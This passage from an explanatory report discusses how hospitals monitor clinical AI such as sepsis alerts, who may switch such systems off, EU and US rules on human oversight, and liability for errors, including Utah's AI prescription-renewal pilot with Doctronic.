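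The hospital has been without alerts for six and a half hours. At the normal rate, the system would have sent about 26 in that time, and if 30 per cent of alerts are right, about 8 of those would have been for patients with sepsis. Switching the system off is safe only if staff still know how to use the checklist.

| Duty | Clinicians | Data scientists | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Report alerts that do not fit the patient | Watch inputs and alert counts | Anyone can raise the alarm |
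| Protect current patients | Re-examine those affected and return to older checks | List everyone scored since the fault began | Senior clinician on duty |
| Find the cause | Report changes in care on the wards | Trace the fault with IT and the laboratory | Data scientist |
| Switch the system off | Judge the harm of stopping and of carrying on | Advise how far staff can trust the output | Clinical owner, or the data scientist on call if the owner is out of reach |
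| Approve its return | Read the charts behind a sample of new alerts | Test the repair on stored and live data | Both, jointly |
| Prevent a repeat | Update training and the fallback plan | Add or adjust alarms | Oversight committee |

The following week, the committee would ask why the laboratory could change its units without telling anyone. Feng and colleagues advise AI teams to join the mailing lists where hospitals announce such changes. Panch and colleagues want registries that record which patients have been exposed to which AI system. With such a registry, the data scientist could list the twelve patients in minutes.

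The same mistake in the opposite direction would be more dangerous. If the software was set up for milligrams and the laboratory switched to millimoles, a worrying lactate of 4 would register as very low. Alerts would fall, and no one at the bedside would complain. The data scientist would probably have to raise the alarm, and clinicians would have to search for septic patients the software had missed.

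### Hospitals without a team

Many hospitals have nobody to do the data scientist's job. *The “Ecosystem as a Service (EaaS)” approach to advance clinical artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that clinical AI has been largely confined to major academic centres because it needs data, technical staff and money. Other hospitals have to pay for their own team, buy a service that may not suit their patients, or go without.

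*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 55 people across the healthcare sector in four European countries. They said that tasks and responsibilities were not clearly divided, and that clinicians and IT specialists had different views. They also said that hospitals are organised so differently that one hospital's arrangements are hard to transfer to another.

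**Monitoring by the vendor.** The company that sells a system can also monitor it. Feng and colleagues note that this saves the hospital work and lets the company learn from many sites, but it also means the company judges its own product. If the share of correct alerts drops from 30 to 20 per cent, the company has an incentive to blame the hospital's data or report a different measure that held steady. A hospital that does all the monitoring itself can choose the measures but can't compare its results with other sites. Feng and colleagues think the two will usually share the work, with the hospital making local adjustments and the company making larger updates that need data from many sites.

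They still want someone independent to do the monitoring, even if the company helps design it. One option is to extend national schemes that monitor drug side effects, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative. The regulator could then suspend a system's licence if it got substantially worse at several hospitals.

A small hospital that belongs to a larger group can use the group's specialists. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019, after building it at its main hospital. A small independent hospital would have to buy this help, and the contract should specify who answers calls at night.

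**Regional centres.** Several independent hospitals could also fund a joint centre, which would have more staff and more data. Suppose each of ten hospitals has 10 sepsis alerts a week and the share of correct alerts falls from 30 to 15 per cent. One hospital would need about 84 alerts, or more than eight weeks, before its share left the normal range. The ten together would collect that many in six days. But if the fault affected only one hospital, the combined share would fall only to 28.5 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The centre would therefore have to watch each hospital's inputs separately, which is practical because a broken laboratory feed can be detected without data on outcomes.

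All of these options still require local staff. A remote analyst could have spotted the lactate error but could not have re-examined the twelve patients. A small hospital needs at least a clinician on every shift who can hide the system's output, a fallback that staff have practised, and its own record of the software version in use, and it would do better to wait until it has them. Ngwu also recommends an independent record, and would delay a launch if responsibility were unclear or staff could not act on the output in time.

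### Who has the last word?

Staff could easily agree about the lactate error once someone had found it. They are more likely to disagree about a system that has got worse but is still somewhat useful. Suppose only 15 per cent of sepsis alerts are now right, down from 30 per cent at launch. The data scientist wants to stop the alerts, while the emergency physicians say that finding one real case in about seven alerts is still worth their time.

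The clinical owner has a good claim to decide. She knows what staff would do without the alerts and can weigh a wasted call against a missed case. A broader reason for putting clinicians in charge, offered by Panch and colleagues, is that AI is more like the knowledge a doctor applies than like a drug or a device. However, the owner may have spent years promoting the system. She may also struggle to judge the statistics, since nurses and physicians at Duke told interviewers that they lacked the knowledge to assess the model's validity.

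A joint committee would combine the knowledge of clinicians and data scientists. Leiner and colleagues believe that Utrecht's mixed teams lead to the most responsible decisions about when and how to use an algorithm, though they do not compare these teams with other arrangements. However, committees are slow, and one that meets monthly cannot respond to an urgent problem between meetings. Each member may also assume that another is monitoring the system.

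An independent team doesn't have to defend a product or please a department. Feng and colleagues argue against companies monitoring their own products, and their argument applies equally to a hospital's own developers. But an independent team sees no patients, and it may stop systems too readily, because people would blame it for harm from a faulty alert it had allowed but would rarely trace a missed case to its decision to switch the alerts off. Few hospitals could afford to keep such a team on call overnight.

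Who should be able to switch a system off depends on how urgent the decision is and how easily the hospital can reverse it. Either the clinical owner or the data scientist on call should be able to switch off a sepsis alert alone, because staff can fall back on ordinary care for a few hours. Switching a system off is riskier when nobody else on site can do its work, such as reading retinal photographs in a remote clinic. The clinical owner should normally make that decision, unless the fault puts patients in immediate danger.

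A joint committee can decide later whether to withdraw the system permanently or tolerate a lasting decline in its performance. The committee should hear from someone who neither built the system nor depends on it, and a different group should be responsible for promoting its use. Before launch, the hospital can also put in writing the minimum share of alerts that must be correct for the system to stay on. If that minimum were 20 per cent, the alerts in this example would already be off, and the physicians would have to persuade the committee to turn them back on.

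## What does the law require of the supervisors, and who is liable for a missed error?

Rules in Europe and the United States call for a clinician or another trained person to supervise medical AI, but none of the main ones requires a hospital to employ a data scientist. If the clinician misses an error, courts have few earlier cases to help them divide liability among the clinician, her employer and the developer.

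### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act's official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the maker to supply such a system in a form that lets human supervisors understand its limits, monitor it and notice unexpected performance. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

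The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital would fail the authority requirement if it gave the job to a nurse who could not switch off the alerts, and would arguably fail the support requirement if it gave a consultant 200 cases in an afternoon.

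Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because planted errors misled even trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The Act does not require hospitals to measure the share of errors their supervisors catch, and it sets no minimum for that share.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some hospital software may have the earlier deadline.

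The amendment took machinery off the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, but left medical devices on it. The European Commission can still relax Article 14 for devices if EU device law already gives equal protection. It cannot relax Article 26, so the hospital's duties will remain. But the training duty is now weaker. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

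Older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company first sells a sepsis model in 2027 and a private hospital installs the same model in 2029, the high-risk duties will apply to neither unless the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from reassessing products already in use, but it also discourages them from updating old designs.

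### The American rules

The United States has no single law on supervising medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the states regulate the clinicians who use it.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

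- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now generally does not regulate software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 version treated such software as a device.

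The last condition relies on clinicians using their chance to check, and nobody has measured how well that safeguard works. An exempt product can still reach a hospital without FDA review.

Once software that counts as a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, normally within 30 days, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. This system works better for broken equipment, such as an infusion pump, than for missed predictions. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who then dies, staff may put the death down to the disease and never file a report.

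A maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, their risks and how the maker will test them.

For example, a plan might let a company retrain its sepsis model every year if sensitivity stays at or above 80 per cent on an agreed test set. If a retrained version scored 83 per cent, the company could release it without a new application. It could not use the plan to release one that scored 78 per cent, or a version for children. A version that passes could still do worse at a particular hospital, so hospitals need to know when the software changes.

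The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should keep checking a system's performance after they adopt it. The two organisations said that more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

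Some states regulate practitioners' review of AI output. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if they review all the records it creates, in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law sets no minimum time for the review and no test of how many errors the practitioner catches.

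### Do any of the rules require a data scientist?

| Rule | Who reviews or supervises | Who measures performance | Must the hospital have a data scientist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained people whom the hospital appoints | Mainly the company | No |
| US decision-support exemption | A clinician who can check the reasons | Nobody in particular | No |
| FDA device rules | Depends on the device | The maker, when it tests changes and reports harm | No |
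| Joint Commission guidance | People whom the hospital appoints | The hospital, voluntarily | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | The practitioner | Nobody in particular | No |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Doctors | The company | No |

Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to giving the hospital a statistical duty. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, according to Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It would struggle to judge this without someone trained in statistics. The 2026 amendment also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, in which it could explain that "competence" includes the ability to measure a system's performance.

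A hospital can satisfy most of the present rules with a careful doctor who sees only her own cases. But if the law required hospitals to employ a data scientist, many small ones could not comply and would have to do without AI. Lawmakers could instead require access to a data scientist, which a regional centre could provide.

### A harmful renewal that a doctor approved

Suppose a hospital clinic buys software to handle prescription renewals, and a doctor approves each one before it goes to the pharmacy. A woman asks the software for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and mentions in the chat that she was recently in the hospital for kidney trouble. The software leaves this out of its summary and recommends the renewal. The doctor reads the summary but not the transcript, and approves the renewal. Two weeks later, the woman collapses with a dangerously high potassium level, which lisinopril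 can cause in people with failing kidneys.

In an American court, the patient could sue the doctor for negligence. She would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and so caused her injury. The doctor could hardly deny the duty, because she signed the renewal. The dispute would probably be about the doctor's failure to open the transcript, which looks negligent if careful doctors normally open it. She has a better defence if they normally rely on the summary. Reviewing an AI system's work is so new that expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about what is normal.

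A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, but often not for the negligence of independent contractors. The woman could also sue the hospital over its own decisions, such as buying the software without a local test or allowing the doctor only 72 seconds per case. The approval times in the hospital's records would be useful evidence.

A measured catch rate would also be useful evidence, which gives hospitals a reason not to measure it. A hospital that found its reviewers caught only 60 per cent of errors, and did nothing, would look worse in court than one that had never checked. Some American laws keep internal quality reviews out of court, but their coverage varies. However, a court might also find a hospital negligent for failing to measure.

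The woman could sue the developer, arguing that the software was defective or that the company had failed to warn doctors about incomplete summaries. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes this claim harder to win. The company would also argue that the doctor's review was meant to catch such mistakes. Its contract with the hospital might require the hospital to pay any damages.

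A European patient may soon have an easier claim against the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The AI Act could also affect such disputes. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the person in charge of oversight followed the instructions will matter after a harmful event.

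The doctor's position would be much stronger if the woman had not mentioned her kidneys, because nothing in the transcript or the pharmacy records would have shown the danger. The main question would then be whether the company and the hospital should have let the software recommend renewals without access to her medical record.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewing doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

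This could happen even to a fairly good reviewer. Suppose she checks 200 renewals a day for 200 days a year, or 40,000 in all. If one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful, she will see 40 harmful ones. If she catches 60 per cent of them, she will stop 24 and approve 16. Her name will be on all 16 approvals, and no court will hear about the 24 harmful recommendations she stopped.

Negligence law does not require perfection, so she would not automatically be liable for all 16. A court should ask what a careful doctor could have noticed in the time available. But a lawyer can show the jury the one sentence in a long transcript that mentions the kidneys, which makes the warning look obvious even though the doctor came across it among hundreds of harmless cases.

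Freeing reviewers from all liability would give them less reason to read carefully, and injured patients could lose a claim against an insured doctor. A fairer rule would hold a reviewer responsible for what she could have found with the time, information and authority she had, and hold her employer responsible for those conditions. A hospital can make responsibility easier to determine by writing down exactly what she must check and recording what the software showed her. It should also confirm that her malpractice insurance covers the work.

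### What Utah waived

Utah's agreement with Doctronic treats professional discipline separately from patients' claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber on a prescription renewal and do not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider.

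Read literally, the waiver gives doctors an incentive to do less. It protects a doctor who only lends her name to a renewal from discipline under those rules, but it may not protect one who phones the patient to ask about her kidneys or takes a call from a worried pharmacist. It also may not protect doctors who carry out pre-issuance review, since they too do more than lend their names. There is a reasonable argument for holding these doctors to the usual standards, because they exercise clinical judgement. But a doctor considering the job would want the state to confirm which rules apply to her.

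Patients can still sue despite the waiver, because the agreement preserves any legal remedies available to people harmed by the technology. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and requires the company to protect the two state agencies from claims arising from its work. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to correct the problem, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can pursue its normal remedies.

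An injured patient might still have trouble proving her case. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this rule. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. The agreement does not specify that patients can see the log, so a patient might have to sue to find out what information the system had.

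The pharmacist's liability is also unclear. Pharmacists already have a duty to question prescriptions that look wrong, and the law firm Quarles asks in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* how that duty applies when an AI system makes the renewal decision. The question will matter more once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.

### The FDA stays out

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the system falls under the FDA's authority.

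The exemption for decision support seems a poor fit for Doctronic because its system deals directly with patients and, after the first phase, no doctor will review a renewal before the pharmacy receives it. However, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) quotes an article warning that inaction would leave clinicians and patients "without safety assurances". The FDA's signal is not a ruling that the system is safe or lawful, and the agency could change its position.

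The state is therefore the pilot's main regulator. ABC News reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees it. The usual gap in the rules is the opposite, with no requirement for AI expertise. The board may well understand the company's performance figures, but it needs doctors to judge which disagreements between the AI and its reviewers are dangerous.

### Who answers for Doctronic's mistakes?

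The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. She said courts have not settled this, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an opinion article from *JAMA Health Forum*. The state's agreement preserves patients' existing remedies but creates no new ones, so if a court enforced the disclaimer, a patient might have little left to claim. American courts often refuse to enforce such terms in medical care, but they have yet to rule on Doctronic's.

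The same article complained in March that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. Utah has since published results and started an independent evaluation, which largely answers that criticism. The state has been less clear about liability. During the first phase, an injured patient can sue a doctor because of the doctors' review that the Utah Department of Commerce cited to the medical board. If no doctor reviewed her renewal in time, she may be able to sue only the company.

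Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The policy could help if a patient wins damages the company could not otherwise afford to pay. But liability insurance usually pays only up to a limit, and only when the insured company is legally responsible, which is in doubt here. JD Supra describes the pilot as having contractual malpractice coverage for AI decisions, but the signed agreement, which requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, does not mention insurance or set a minimum amount.

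Mello considers most of the drugs in the pilot low risk and worries more that the AI's role will expand quickly once a state has approved its use. Before that happens, Utah could settle much of the uncertainty about liability by requiring each company to accept the responsibility of the doctor who would otherwise have signed the prescription, drop any disclaimer that conflicts with this, and carry a stated minimum of insurance.
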